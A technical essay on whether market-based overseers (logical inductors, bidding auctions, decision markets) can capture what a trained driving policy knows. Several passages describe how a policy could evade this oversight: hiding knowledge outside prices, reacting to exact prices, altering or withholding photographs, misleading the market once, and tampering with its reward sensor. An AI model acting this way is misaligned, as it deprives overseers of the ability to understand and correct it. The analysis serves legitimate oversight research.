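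Suppose a published program that takes until noon to run determines which mornings a gate on the coastal road is open. The gate is open about half the time, so "the gate is open on day $n$" trades at 50 cents. The policy has found a shortcut that gives the right answer in a second, and it takes the coastal road exactly when the gate is open. An overseer going by the market price sees the agent keep choosing a road with an even chance of being blocked, yet never meet a closed gate.

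Suppose we add a trader, the copier, that contains the shortcut. For simplicity, assume every trader divides all its money between "open" and "shut" in proportion to its beliefs, so the price is the wealth-weighted average of those beliefs. The copier starts with a millionth of the money and bets everything on the shortcut's answer, while the others split their money evenly. Each time a day's bets settle, the copier's wealth doubles relative to everyone else's.

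| Days settled | Copier's share of the money | Price of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 50.0¢ |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50.1¢ |
| 15 | 3.2% | 51.6¢ |
| 20 | 51.2% | 75.6¢ |
| 25 | 97.1% | 98.6¢ |

For two weeks, the policy uses information that the market prices barely reflect. Ten days later, the overseer can read almost all of it from the prices.

Several theorems make this argument precise for logical inductors. The first is provability induction, which also covered the slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For each day, the shortcut gives either "the gate is open" or "the gate is shut". Each of these sentences can be proved by running the published program, and the shortcut produces the list quickly. The price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ therefore approaches one dollar as $n$ grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy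 started trusting Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the others. In this case, the policy corresponds to Ramanujan and the market to Hardy.

A shortcut that is right only 80% of the time needs a different theorem, called recurring unbiasedness. Across the mornings when the shortcut gives "open", the gap between the average price of "open" and the share of those mornings on which the gate was open keeps returning to zero. If traders can work out each result before the market has to price the next one, as they can with a gate whose program finishes at noon, a companion theorem shows that the gap shrinks to zero and stays there.

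The theorem on preemptive learning rules out a market whose prices always adjust too late to be useful. If, for every $n$, the price of the $n$th sentence reaches 80 cents at some point after day $n$, then for large $n$ it is already about 80 cents or more on day $n$.

### Calculations that no trader can profit from

All of these guarantees concern the limit, and the copier may take a very long time to affect prices. In the construction, trader number $k$ joins on day $k$. If the list runs through programs in order of length, a program of $L$ bits comes at about position $2^L$. A copier has to contain the policy, so even a policy of a million bits, which is tiny for a neural network, would delay the copier's first trade until a day whose number has about 300,000 digits. A much shorter trader might rediscover the shortcut, for instance by running the training procedure itself. The designers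 could also put the copier at the front of the list, since the proof works for any order.

The copier also needs enough time to compute its order, but it is limited to polynomial time. The market's own price-setting routine takes far longer, and a policy on the same machine could use that extra time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences, each saying that some extremely distant digit of π is even. The first digit settles one sentence, the second settles the next ten, the third settles the next hundred, and so on. If traders cannot predict the digits, 50 cents is the right price for every sentence. A policy able to calculate one late digit could settle a billion sentences while the market still priced each at 50 cents.

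A trader also has limited data. It receives only the day number and the price history, so an observation reaches the trader only after the deductive process publishes it. If the policy has a camera whose images the deductive process never publishes, a trader can't copy what the policy does with them.

A copier with all the policy's data and computing time can still make money only when its bets settle, and the policy's skill may prevent that. On mornings with gulls, a copier would sell the bet "the agent arrives on time" conditional on taking the coastal road, which trades at 75 cents. But the policy responds to the same gulls by going inland, so the market refunds every sale. The better the policy gets at avoiding the flood, the less the copier earns from predicting the flood's effects. The copier could still profit from the separate sentence "the coastal road is under water at nine" if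 somebody later checks the road. The market might then price the flood correctly but still misprice arriving on time conditional on taking the coastal road.

Some of what the policy has learned may not correspond to any statement that traders price. A trained network can take a wet bend smoothly even if no recognisable part of it represents the speed at which the tyres lose their grip. Traders can bet on "the agent gets round the bend", and that price will rise as the policy improves. An overseer can use the price to judge how well the policy drives, but not to learn how it does so.

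A defender of the copying argument can reasonably reply that some trader on the list contains a decoder, a program that reads the grip limit out of the network's internal activity and bets on it. If the decoder is efficient and somebody eventually measures the grip, that trader makes money too. This reply fails where no efficient decoder exists or where nobody takes the measurement. Nobody would take the measurement for many of the questions an overseer would probably ask about a dangerous plan, since the point of asking is to avoid carrying it out.

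### What the policy can do with today's exact price

The policy also has the exact value of today's price, which traders lack. This matters for self-undermining sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 80 cents. As with the 50-cent threshold earlier, the price ends up too close to 80 cents for efficient traders to tell which side it is on. The fraction of these sentences that are true keeps returning to 80%.

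Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident you are that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. The claim becomes less likely to be true as your confidence in it grows and more likely as your confidence falls, so your confidence hovers around 80%.

If the agent takes the coastal road exactly when "the agent takes the coastal road today" trades below 80 cents, prices determine its action without forecasting it. The contract trades at about 80 cents every day, including the roughly one day in five when the agent goes inland.

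A trader can't imitate this policy, because a trader's orders have to change continuously with the price. A trader could order $1{,}000 \times (0.80 - p)$ shares, buying a hundredth of a share at 79.999 cents and selling a hundredth at 80.001, but it can't switch from buying a whole share to selling one at exactly 80 cents. In effect, traders see today's prices with finite precision. The policy acts after the market has fixed the price, so it can react to the exact price.

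This rarely matters for a policy with a few simple thresholds. The earlier rule, for example, sends the agent inland when the high-tide contract trades above 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved, in a theorem they call introspection, that a logical inductor learns to price statements about its own current prices correctly, except close to the boundary. When the tide contract trades at 90 cents, "the tide contract is above 50 cents" should trade near a dollar, and so should "the agent goes inland". The theorem doesn't cover prices within a small margin of 50 cents, although that margin can shrink over time. A network that responded to the final digits of many prices could be within the margin of some threshold nearly every day.

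Such a network would hide its actions, but not necessarily any knowledge. The final digits of a price contain no information about tides, so the prices might still include everything the policy uses to predict outcomes. Designers could also smooth out the thresholds by letting the probability of each action vary continuously with the prices. The market could then forecast that probability accurately, but the action would also depend on a random number.

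### Letting the market see the policy

If traders could see inside the policy, they would have less to rediscover. Transparency of this kind was discussed under Demski's post, where a commenter compared the predictive part of a mind to a pocket calculator, which doesn't need to share its user's goals. The commenter accepted that a clever enough acting part with any influence over the predictions could fill them with false beliefs if it was determined to. Demski replied that the predictive part probably has information about what the acting part is doing. In theory, an acting part that uses a logical inductor can't reliably fool it, because the inductor would detect the plan and compensate. Demski therefore thought it would help to have a strong guarantee that the predictive part can see what the acting part is doing.

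For example, suppose the policy chooses which photographs of the coastal road reach the market and forwards only those that show a dry road. The road is dry on 60% of mornings. On a morning with no photograph, a naive trader prices "the road is dry" at 60 cents. A trader that knows the forwarding rule can compensate by inferring that the road is wet, so it sells at 60 cents and keeps the money when the bet settles. After enough such mornings, the price falls to nearly zero whenever no photograph arrives, and withholding the pictures no longer misleads anyone who reads the market.

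For this to work, the traders need to be able to read the policy's program and current internal state, and they need enough time to work out what follows from them. They also need a later report on the road from a source the policy doesn't control. If the forwarded photographs were the only evidence, the bets on wet mornings would never settle and the naive trader would keep its money.

Demski's claim also does not cover cases where hardware is corrupted, including the channels that supply observations. If the policy could alter the photographs, traders would make money by predicting the altered versions. The price of "the published photograph shows a dry road" would then be accurate even on a morning when the road was under water.

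The word "reliably" matters too, because a policy could mislead the market once, on the one day when it mattered, without contradicting any of the theorems. Traders learn to expect a trick by making or losing money on earlier examples, and a market can satisfy the logical induction criterion even with bad prices on any finite number of days.

### Where the thinking happens

*Shell games* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, posting as tsvibt, 2022) describes how proposals for safe AI can hide such gaps, even from their inventors. The title refers to the trick in which the ball is never under the cup you lift. Perpetual-motion machines fool audiences in a similar way. One medieval design is a wheel whose weights hang further out on the side that is going down. If someone asks what lifts the weights, the inventor points to the other side of the wheel. If someone asks how the weights move back towards the centre,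 the inventor adds a ramp, and then somebody has to ask how the ramp affects the wheel. Each answer moves the gap to a part of the design that nobody has examined yet.

Someone proposing a safe AI might similarly describe every component as too weak to do harm, while promising that the whole system will transform the world. The ability to transform the world must arise somewhere in the system, and that is where to look for danger. Benson-Tilsen suggests asking when the system gains new understanding, which parts turn that understanding into large effects, and what determines the direction of those effects.

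The market agent's designers can answer these questions in a circle. They might say that the agent works out which road is better in the market, where anyone can look up the price. If it goes inland while the market favours the coast, they can say that the policy merely responds to its situation. If someone asks how the policy learned to respond, they can say that it followed a critic, and that the critic is the market. None of these answers includes what the agent knows about the gulls, which it learned during training and which is stored in the network's weights.

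A partial check is to hold all the prices fixed and vary everything else the policy receives. If the action changes, the policy is using something besides prices. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because the function that maps prices to actions can itself contain knowledge that isn't in the prices. The rule about high tide would pass, even though only its author knew that the road floods.

*Shell games* allows that a design without a fixed answer to these questions might still be safe, just as a building can be sound even though different beams carry the load depending on where people put the furniture. One reviewer liked the comparison with perpetual motion for teaching but wrote that an analogy proves little about any particular proposal. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, and Benson-Tilsen admitted in a comment that the corresponding law for AI designs was not clear.

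Another commenter argued that a system's outward behaviour could count as an agent in its own right, and that this agent, if capable enough, might keep the hidden machinery under control. Benson-Tilsen read the argument twice without following it, but replied that on one interpretation the basic problem remained, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen aim so intently.

### An overseer that knows everything the policy knows

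Benson-Tilsen's examples included other people's defences of a design by Paul Christiano, in which a person answers hard questions by consulting many simulated copies of themselves. Christiano had already tried to define what such an overseer would need in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He considered when a question-answering system is better informed than any computation of a given size, and called such a system ascription universal.

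We can find out what the overseer believes by asking it, just as we can look up a price. A policy may not answer questions, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, we can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves what it must think of each position. We can also look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for a number, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, then in this sense it knows that the number is prime.

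The comparison between the two sets of beliefs takes the point of view of an outside observer. Let $\mathbb{E}$ be the observer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^1$ the overseer's and $\mathbb{E}^2$ those ascribed to the policy. The overseer dominates the policy if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple property $\Phi$ of the two sets of beliefs,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big].$$

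Once the observer has the overseer's estimate, learning the policy's estimate should not change the observer's own. Suppose the market gives the agent a 75% chance of arriving on time by the coastal road, and the policy's behaviour implies 20%. The market passes this test if the observer stays at 75% after learning both numbers. An observer who knows that the policy reacts to gulls would move towards 20%, so the market fails.

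This is close to a formal version of "fully reflected in prices", and it is stronger than what the copying argument can establish. The condition applies to the overseer's current beliefs, not just its beliefs in the limit, and it covers quantities that nobody will ever measure. Christiano wants it to hold for every computation up to a given size, with an overseer only slightly more powerful than that computation.

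If the condition holds, the observer has no reason to expect the policy to trick the overseer. In Christiano's example, a computation proposes a design for a computer with a hidden backdoor, and a universal overseer would know about the backdoor if it was going to work. The policy could still succeed by luck, and a search through many policies might find a lucky one, so Christiano suggests applying the condition to the whole process, including the search. For a trained policy, that means the overseer has to match the training run as well as the network it produced.

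Self-reference is a problem here too, because $X$ might depend on the overseer's own estimate of $X$. Christiano's solution, similar to the one for traders, is to require that the property $\Phi$ not depend on infinitely precise values. Christiano thought that avoiding a paradox required at least a continuity condition of this kind.

One commenter pointed out that the definition's equation fails if the observer has just thought of a random number, since no overseer can know it, and that this failure has nothing to do with safety. Christiano agreed that a better definition would avoid this. Another commenter objected that behaviour alone doesn't reveal beliefs, because the same move might come from a true belief or from a false belief plus a mistake. Christiano's definition avoids choosing between these interpretations by requiring the overseer to do at least as well as all the reasonable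 ones. It leaves "reasonable" informal, beyond requiring that the method of interpretation not do the hard work itself.

Christiano worried most about computations that work for reasons nobody can state, and a trained policy is likely to be one of them. One example is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a large table by solving an optimisation problem and reports a single entry as its forecast. The other entries may amount to accurate beliefs about hundreds of other facts, but they are unlabelled. An overseer can easily check that the reported entry predicts well. To use the others, the overseer has to find out which fact each one represents, and Christiano could only hope that this is not much harder than finding the program.

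For practical systems, Christiano proposed giving the overseer the computation itself as a hint. In one version, two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. They train alongside the policy and have access to its weights and internal activity. The market equivalent would be traders that read the policy's internal state and have plenty of money from the first day. They would not have to wait for a copier to appear on the list, but they would still earn nothing from sentences that never settle. Christiano did not expect any of the practical versions to be universal without a further mechanism.

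## An auction in which the bidders propose the actions

A policy that runs beside a market can use knowledge that the prices lack. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a different design, the boundedly rational inductive agent, in which whoever proposes an action must also put a price on it, and pays if the price was too high.

The agent faces a sequence of decisions, each with a finite list of options, and the option it takes earns a reward between 0 and 1. It has bidders, which the paper calls hypotheses, instead of traders. At each decision, a hypothesis recommends one option and promises a reward, such as the coastal road and 0.8. The agent holds an auction, follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward.

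A hypothesis can't bid more than it owns:

$$\text{bid} = \min(\text{promise}, \text{wealth}).$$

The winner pays its bid and receives whatever reward the agent gets. If it pays 0.8 and the trip earns 0.6, it loses 0.2. The other hypotheses pay nothing and receive nothing for that decision.

All the hypotheses start with no money, so the agent also pays them an allowance. In the paper's example, hypothesis $i$ gets $1/(n i^2)$ at decision $n$. The total paid to any one hypothesis grows without limit over time, so even a bankrupt hypothesis can eventually bid again. But the payments to all the hypotheses at decision $n$ total only about $1.64/n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

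### An offer that pays only those who refuse it

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the design with a problem they call the simplified adversarial offer. The agent can take ½ for certain or gamble. The gamble is worth 1 if the agent's program, run on this decision, takes the ½, and 0 if the program gambles, so an agent that gambles gets nothing.

In standard decision theory, the agent works out what each option is worth and takes the best. It also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including what its own program will do. Suppose the program is deterministic. If the agent knows that it will take the ½, the gamble is worth 1, so it should gamble. If it knows that it will gamble, the gamble is worth 0, so it should take the ½. Either way, the agent does the opposite of what it knows it will do, which is a contradiction, so no such agent can exist.

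The auction avoids the contradiction because it never uses the value of an option the agent didn't take. Suppose there are only two hypotheses. Gambler, number 1 on the list, always recommends the gamble and promises 1. Cautious, number 2, recommends the certain payoff of ½ and promises ½. The opening bids tie at zero, and Gambler wins. Gambler never owns more than 1, so it always bids everything it has.

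| Decision | Gambler's wealth and bid | Cautious's wealth | Cautious's bid | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Gambler | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Gambler | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | Gambler | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 | Cautious | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 | Gambler | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.50 | Cautious | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Cautious | 0.5 |
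| 8 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.50 | Gambler | 0 |

Each win costs Gambler all its money, so it has to save its allowance until it can outbid 0.5 again. Its next wins come at decisions 13, 22, 36, 60 and 99, with each gap about 1.65 times as long as the one before. The agent gambles ten times in the first hundred decisions and earns an average of 0.45 per decision. As the gambles get rarer, the average approaches 0.5.

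### The two conditions

Oesterheld and colleagues define such an agent by two conditions, which constructions other than the auction could also meet.

- *No overestimation.* The agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. If $e_t$ is the estimate and $r_t$ the reward at decision $t$, the average of $e_t - r_t$ over the first $T$ decisions must have a limit no higher than zero, or at least stay below any positive number from some point on.
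- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. The evidence comes from tests, which are decisions where the agent did what the hypothesis recommended. Add up reward minus promise over the tests so far. At the decisions where the agent rejects the higher promise, this total must fall without limit.

In the example, the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by a total of about 5.1 over the first hundred decisions, or 0.05 per decision. The hypotheses have no money to lose beyond their allowances, so the total excess can't grow faster than the allowances, and the average goes to zero. Gambler promises 1 in each test and gets 0, so after ten tests its rewards minus its promises total −10, which entitles the agent to reject it.

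Neither condition is much use on its own. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed amount, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, and a distant binary digit of π that it cannot predict. An agent that always took the digit and alternated between estimates of 0 and 1 would not overestimate on average, but would choose badly half the time.

Coverage rules this out. One hypothesis recommends the certain amount and promises exactly that amount. Because it always delivers what it promises, the agent can reject it only finitely often, so from some point on the agent's estimate is at least the amount on offer. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than ½. Provided the tests don't happen to favour zeros, it earns more than it promises, so the agent's estimate must also be at least about ½. The estimates therefore average at least 0.6, and the agent's rewards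 must too, since it may not overestimate. This requires taking the digit when the alternative is 0.3 and the certain amount when it is 0.7.

If the agent dropped the promises and followed whichever hypothesis had earned the most in its tests, biased testing could mislead it, as Oesterheld and colleagues show. Suppose half the decisions are poor, offering 0.2 or 0.4, and half are rich, offering 0.6 or 0.9. One hypothesis always picks the larger number. A worse one picks the smallest number above ½, if there is one. If the agent tests the better hypothesis only on poor decisions and the worse one only on rich decisions, they earn 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse one looks better. With promises, the better hypothesis promises 0.4 on poor decisions and 0.9 on rich ones. It keeps both promises, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it.

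### Nobody can bet against an option

In the 5 and 10 problem, the rich pessimist could underprice the ten without losing money. In this auction, it can stop the agent from taking the ten only by outbidding every hypothesis that recommends it. If the five gives a reward of 0.5 and the ten gives 1, a hypothesis that recommends the ten can promise 1 and deliver it. The pessimist must then bid 1 to earn 0.5, so it loses 0.5 on each decision. With savings of 1,000, it would run out of money after about 2,000 decisions.

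The agent therefore tests underrated options without random numbers or a rule that forces it to explore. But these tests can still do permanent damage. A hypothesis that recommends driving into the sea and promises a reward of 1 will be tested, just as Gambler was, and the allowance ensures that it can afford the test. Like the model behind random exploration, the theory evaluates each decision only by the reward from that decision.

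### What the agent eventually learns

Suppose one option at every decision guarantees at least a certain reward, and an efficient program can identify both the option and the amount. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward eventually is at least the average of those guaranteed amounts. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the guaranteed option and promises exactly the guaranteed amount. The agent therefore learns to take the ½ in the adversarial offer and to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Nobody can keep extracting money from it if it can always walk away.

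A similar theorem covers options whose rewards look random to the agent, as distant digits of π may. If no rule within the agent's computing limits can pick out decisions on which the option yields more or less than its stated average, the agent eventually earns at least that average, as it does with real lotteries.

These guarantees require the agent to do more computing than its hypotheses. If the agent could run within the same time limit, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis, and the coverage condition would fail. The auction needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses, by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designers like. But as with logical inductors, the guarantees don't limit how long the agent may take to start behaving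 well.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove what game theorists call a "folk theorem", a result that many different outcomes are stable. Two of these agents playing a game can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself \$1 by defecting, and mutual cooperation earns each player \$3, so cooperation is possible.

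The proof relies on when the tests take place. Both agents usually cooperate, but on rare occasions one tests its more optimistic hypotheses while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises \$4 then earns \$1, so the agent has evidence against it and keeps cooperating. Garrabrant's exploring agent learned to defect because its opponent kept cooperating during its tests. But the theorem doesn't show that two auctions would cooperate on their own, because the agents in the proof follow a schedule written for the purpose. The theorem also allows outcomes barely better than mutual defection.

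### Why not act on a logical inductor's prices?

Oesterheld and colleagues consider choosing actions by expected utility under a logical inductor's prices, but reject this because of the problem Garrabrant found with untaken actions. Random tests would fix that problem, and they accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise in practice. They object to requiring randomisation because a theory of rational choice should assume as little as possible about the agent's situation, and an agent without a source of randomness still has to choose.

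They also object to minimising regret, the goal that usually justifies randomising. Regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what the best option would have paid. In their version of Newcomb's problem, option A pays $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{p}{2}$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent takes A, and option B pays $\tfrac{p}{4}$ more. An agent certain to take A earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because B would have paid 1. An agent certain to take B has no regret but earns only 0.25, so minimising regret would mean giving up two-thirds of the reward.

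The two approaches may be compatible. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could use a logical inductor with pseudorandom tests to build an agent that meets their conditions.

### What an overseer can look up

In the auction, price and action come from the same bidder, so the agent has no separate acting part with private information. Suppose one hypothesis predicts a flooded road when there are gulls on the sea wall. On clear mornings it recommends the coast road and promises 0.80, and when there are gulls it recommends the inland road and promises 0.65. A rival always recommends the coast road and promises 0.75. The rival loses the auction on clear mornings and wins it on flooded ones, when it earns perhaps 0.20 instead of the promised 0.75, so it soon runs out of money. The first hypothesis then chooses the road, whereas the copier in the earlier market earned little from its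 information about the gulls.

The overseer, however, sees only "inland, 0.65". The gulls affect both the recommendation and the promise, but don't appear in either. To find out why the agent avoids the coast, the overseer would have to work out how the winning program works, which may be as hard as doing so for a neural network.

The estimate also forecasts only reward, so an overseer can't use it to find the probability that the car will be damaged or that somebody will switch off the log. Even for reward, the condition only ensures that the estimates aren't too high on average. An agent that estimates 0.6 for every trip meets the condition if its trips average a reward of 0.6, even if one in a hundred ends with the car in the sea.

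If the agent uses the auction, the overseer can also read the losing bids. If the overseer is thinking of banning the coastal road, for example, the highest bid for another road shows what the agent would estimate after the ban. A low bid is ambiguous, because the bidder may expect little or may be short of money. A high bid is better evidence if the bidder has often won before, since it would have lost money by promising too much.

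An overseer could also ask about a risk by offering the agent a choice between a contract that pays 1 if the car gets damaged and a certain 0.10. After enough similar offers, the agent's choices would show whether it puts the risk above or below 10%. But the agent has to learn from contracts that settle, so this method can't reveal much about a plan that nobody carries out. The two conditions also don't ensure that the agent's answers to related questions are consistent with each other, whereas a logical inductor's prices eventually become consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a modified criterion could also require coherent beliefs, but leave the question open.

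### Auctions for the right to act

Letting programs bid for control is a much older idea. In the 1980s the computer scientist John Holland designed "classifier systems", whose history Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber recount in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Each classifier is a rule with a condition and a message, and some messages trigger actions. When a classifier's condition holds, it bids to post its message, and the winners pay the classifiers that were active one step earlier. A rule that only sets up a later success can therefore earn money too. But the system could create money out of nothing, which could cause inflation.

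Under the stricter rules of Eric Baum's Hayek machine, one agent at a time owns the right to act and sells it to the highest bidder. Suppose a trip earns 1 on arrival. One agent pays 0.8 for control at the start, drives to the junction and sells control to a second agent for 0.9. The second agent finishes the trip and collects the reward, so each makes a profit of 0.1. Baum writes in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that the market price comes to estimate the future reward from using an agent. This is an advantage over the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, which counts only the reward from the current decision.

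Baum's machine learned to solve difficult puzzles about stacking coloured blocks, but Kwee and colleagues found a later version hard to reproduce. With five hand-written rules, their copy built stacks of 20 blocks within 800 runs. When it had to find the rules itself, it typically got stuck at five blocks. In a small maze that required one bit of memory, it found a solution after about 1,000 runs. The eight surviving agents all bid 100, exactly the reward for reaching the food. These bids forecast the reward perfectly, but an observer could not have used them to tell an agent that stepped north from one that wrote to the memory.

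In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) call this kind of auction a "deep market", because a single good, the state of the world, passes through a chain of owners. They also propose a "wide market", which divides the state into many goods. An agent that turns iron ore into steel would buy only ore, and wouldn't have to value the rest of the world. Many agents could work at once, and an overseer would have a price for every good instead of one price for everything. But finding prices at which all the trades balance is often intractable, and they assume a routine that does it. They list generalising the coverage condition to wide markets as future work.

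*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds a deep market out of language-model agents. Each agent has a prompt that determines when it may bid, a prompt that determines what it does, a fixed bid and some money. The system removes bankrupt agents and makes new ones by revising the prompts of rich and failed agents. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a population based on a small Llama model averaged 43.9% and reached 57.0% in its best run, against 51.9% for the same model working alone without the population's limits on output. On financial research questions, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without the auction and 26.0% without the step that replaces failed agents. Most of the benefit there seems to come from revising the prompts rather than from bidding.

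An overseer would learn less from these bids than from Baum's. The system sets a newcomer's bid just above its competitors' at the first auction it can enter, which guarantees it one trial. The bid never changes after that, so it is the same for an easy question and a hopeless one. If an agent survives for a long time, its income has roughly covered its bids and rent, but its bid is not a forecast for the current task. However, anyone can read the prompts to learn at least part of what the winner is trying to do.

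### Whether a trainer can correct anything by adding a bidder

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that markets could provide "complete feedback", meaning that a trainer can make any change they want to the system. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the trainer can only give or withhold reward, but in a market the trainer could add a trader who profits if a change is beneficial, whether the change is to an action or to the way the system learns. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say this depends on well-designed incentives and the claim still needs formal results.

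In the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, the incentives can favor tampering with the reward sensor. Suppose a hypothesis promises a reward of 1 and delivers it by making the sensor always read 1. By the theorem on guaranteed payoffs, the agent's average reward must then approach 1, so the agent must either tamper or find something else that yields as much reward. A trainer can add a bidder that recommends leaving the sensor alone, but if honest work yields a reward of 0.8, that bidder loses money whenever it outbids the tamperer.

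In a logical inductor, a trainer could add a trader that works out another trader's orders and places the opposite ones. This is impossible in the auction because nobody can bet against a proposal. That rule ruins the pessimist in the 5 and 10 problem, but it also protects the tamperer.

The trainer could give the new bidder a large sum of money instead. Suppose the other bidders promise 0.8 and deliver it, while asking a supervisor for permission earns 0.6. A bidder that recommends asking and promises 0.9 wins every auction and loses 0.3 each time. With 300 units of money, it can make the agent ask permission in about 1,000 decisions. The agent then returns to its earlier behavior unless the trainer gives the bidder more money or rewards asking.

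Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also mention the possibility of replacing the fixed reward with "consumers" who bid for the states of the world they want. Tampering with a sensor would then earn nothing unless a consumer paid for the result. But the consumers would still have to recognise bad states, and a bidder could profit by making a bad state look good.

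## Decision markets: paying forecasters whose forecasts decide the action

A decision maker can also buy forecasts from outsiders who care only about their fee. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed doing this with a decision market, which runs one conditional market for each available action. The decision maker, whom economists call the principal, reads the final prices, chooses an action by a published decision rule, and refunds all bets in the markets for the other actions. The simplest rule, the max rule, is to take the action with the best forecast.

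Under the max rule, prices determine the action, and the principal adds no private information. But the forecasters know that their forecasts determine which action the principal takes, and therefore which forecasts anyone can check.

### Paying for honest forecasts

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the stated probability and what then happens. The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 25% chance. An honest report has an expected score of

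$$0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.75 \ln 0.75 = -0.562,$$

while a report of 50% scores −0.693 whatever happens. The principal can add a fixed fee to make the payments positive without changing the incentives.

In general, let $s_o(p)$ be the score for a forecast $p$ when the outcome is $o$. The rule is proper if, for every belief $q$ and every report $p$,

$$\sum_o q_o\, s_o(q) \;\ge\; \sum_o q_o\, s_o(p),$$

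and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = q$. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. So is the Brier rule, which subtracts the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 or 0.

Honest forecasters still earn more on some events than on others. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest forecast scores −0.693 on average for an event with a 50% chance, but −0.056 for an event with a 1% chance. This is harmless if forecasters can't influence which event comes up.

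### A false forecast that nobody can check

*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) gives an example in which the forecaster does have that influence, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) repeats it with the logarithmic rule. In a version with the two roads, the coastal road gets the principal to a meeting on time with probability 0.5, and the inland road with probability 0.25. The forecaster knows both probabilities, and the principal follows the max rule.

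| Forecast for coastal road | Forecast for inland road | Road taken | Forecaster's expected score | True chance of arriving on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | Coastal | −0.693 | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | Inland | −0.562 | 25% |

The forecaster gains 0.131 by understating the coastal road's chances, and this halves the principal's chance of arriving on time. The inland road is worse but more predictable, and the forecast for it is accurate, so a principal who compared forecasts with results for years would find nothing wrong. The incentive to lie isn't specific to the logarithmic score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) calculate in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that the same lie raises the expected score under the Brier rule from −0.25 to about −0.19.

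Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when the principal uses the max rule. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it can't pay the forecaster extra because the principal arrived on time. Under a quasi-strictly proper rule, full honesty maximises the forecaster's expected score, and the forecaster expects to score strictly less after causing a worse action or misstating the chances for the action taken. Lies about other actions may go unpunished if they don't change the choice.

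The action with the more predictable outcome can be much worse. In Hudson's example, a hospital can give extra care to patients who have a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest forecast scores −0.500 on average if they get the care and −0.325 if they don't. The forecaster therefore does best by claiming that the extra care would raise mortality above 90%.

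### Paying by results

The theorem allows asymmetric rules, which pay more when the principal likes the outcome. Suppose the forecaster receives \$1 if the principal arrives on time and nothing otherwise. The forecaster then expects to earn 50 cents if the principal takes the coastal road and 25 cents if the principal takes the inland road, so both the forecaster and the principal prefer the coastal road. But the payment doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster who puts the coastal road at 90% earns as much as an honest one.

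Boeken and colleagues add a small accuracy bonus to fix this. The principal must know a lower bound on the gap between the expected values of any two actions, and keep the bonus below it. Here the gap is 25 cents, so the bonus could be 20 cents times one minus the squared error. On average, an honest forecast then earns 65 cents, a 90% forecast for the coastal road earns about 62 cents, and the lie that sends the principal inland earns 41 cents.

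Without a known gap, the principal can learn less from a single forecaster. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises a 2020 result by Oesterheld and Conitzer as showing that, when reports drive the decision, the principal can elicit only the expected utility of the recommended action. A price list that gave only this figure would be little help to an overseer who wants to know whether the car will be damaged.

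### Why a market can reward the wrong action

In a market, each forecaster usually earns the new price's score minus the old price's score, so that the principal doesn't pay twice for the same information. This gives forecasters a motive to steer the decision that has nothing to do with predictability. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%.

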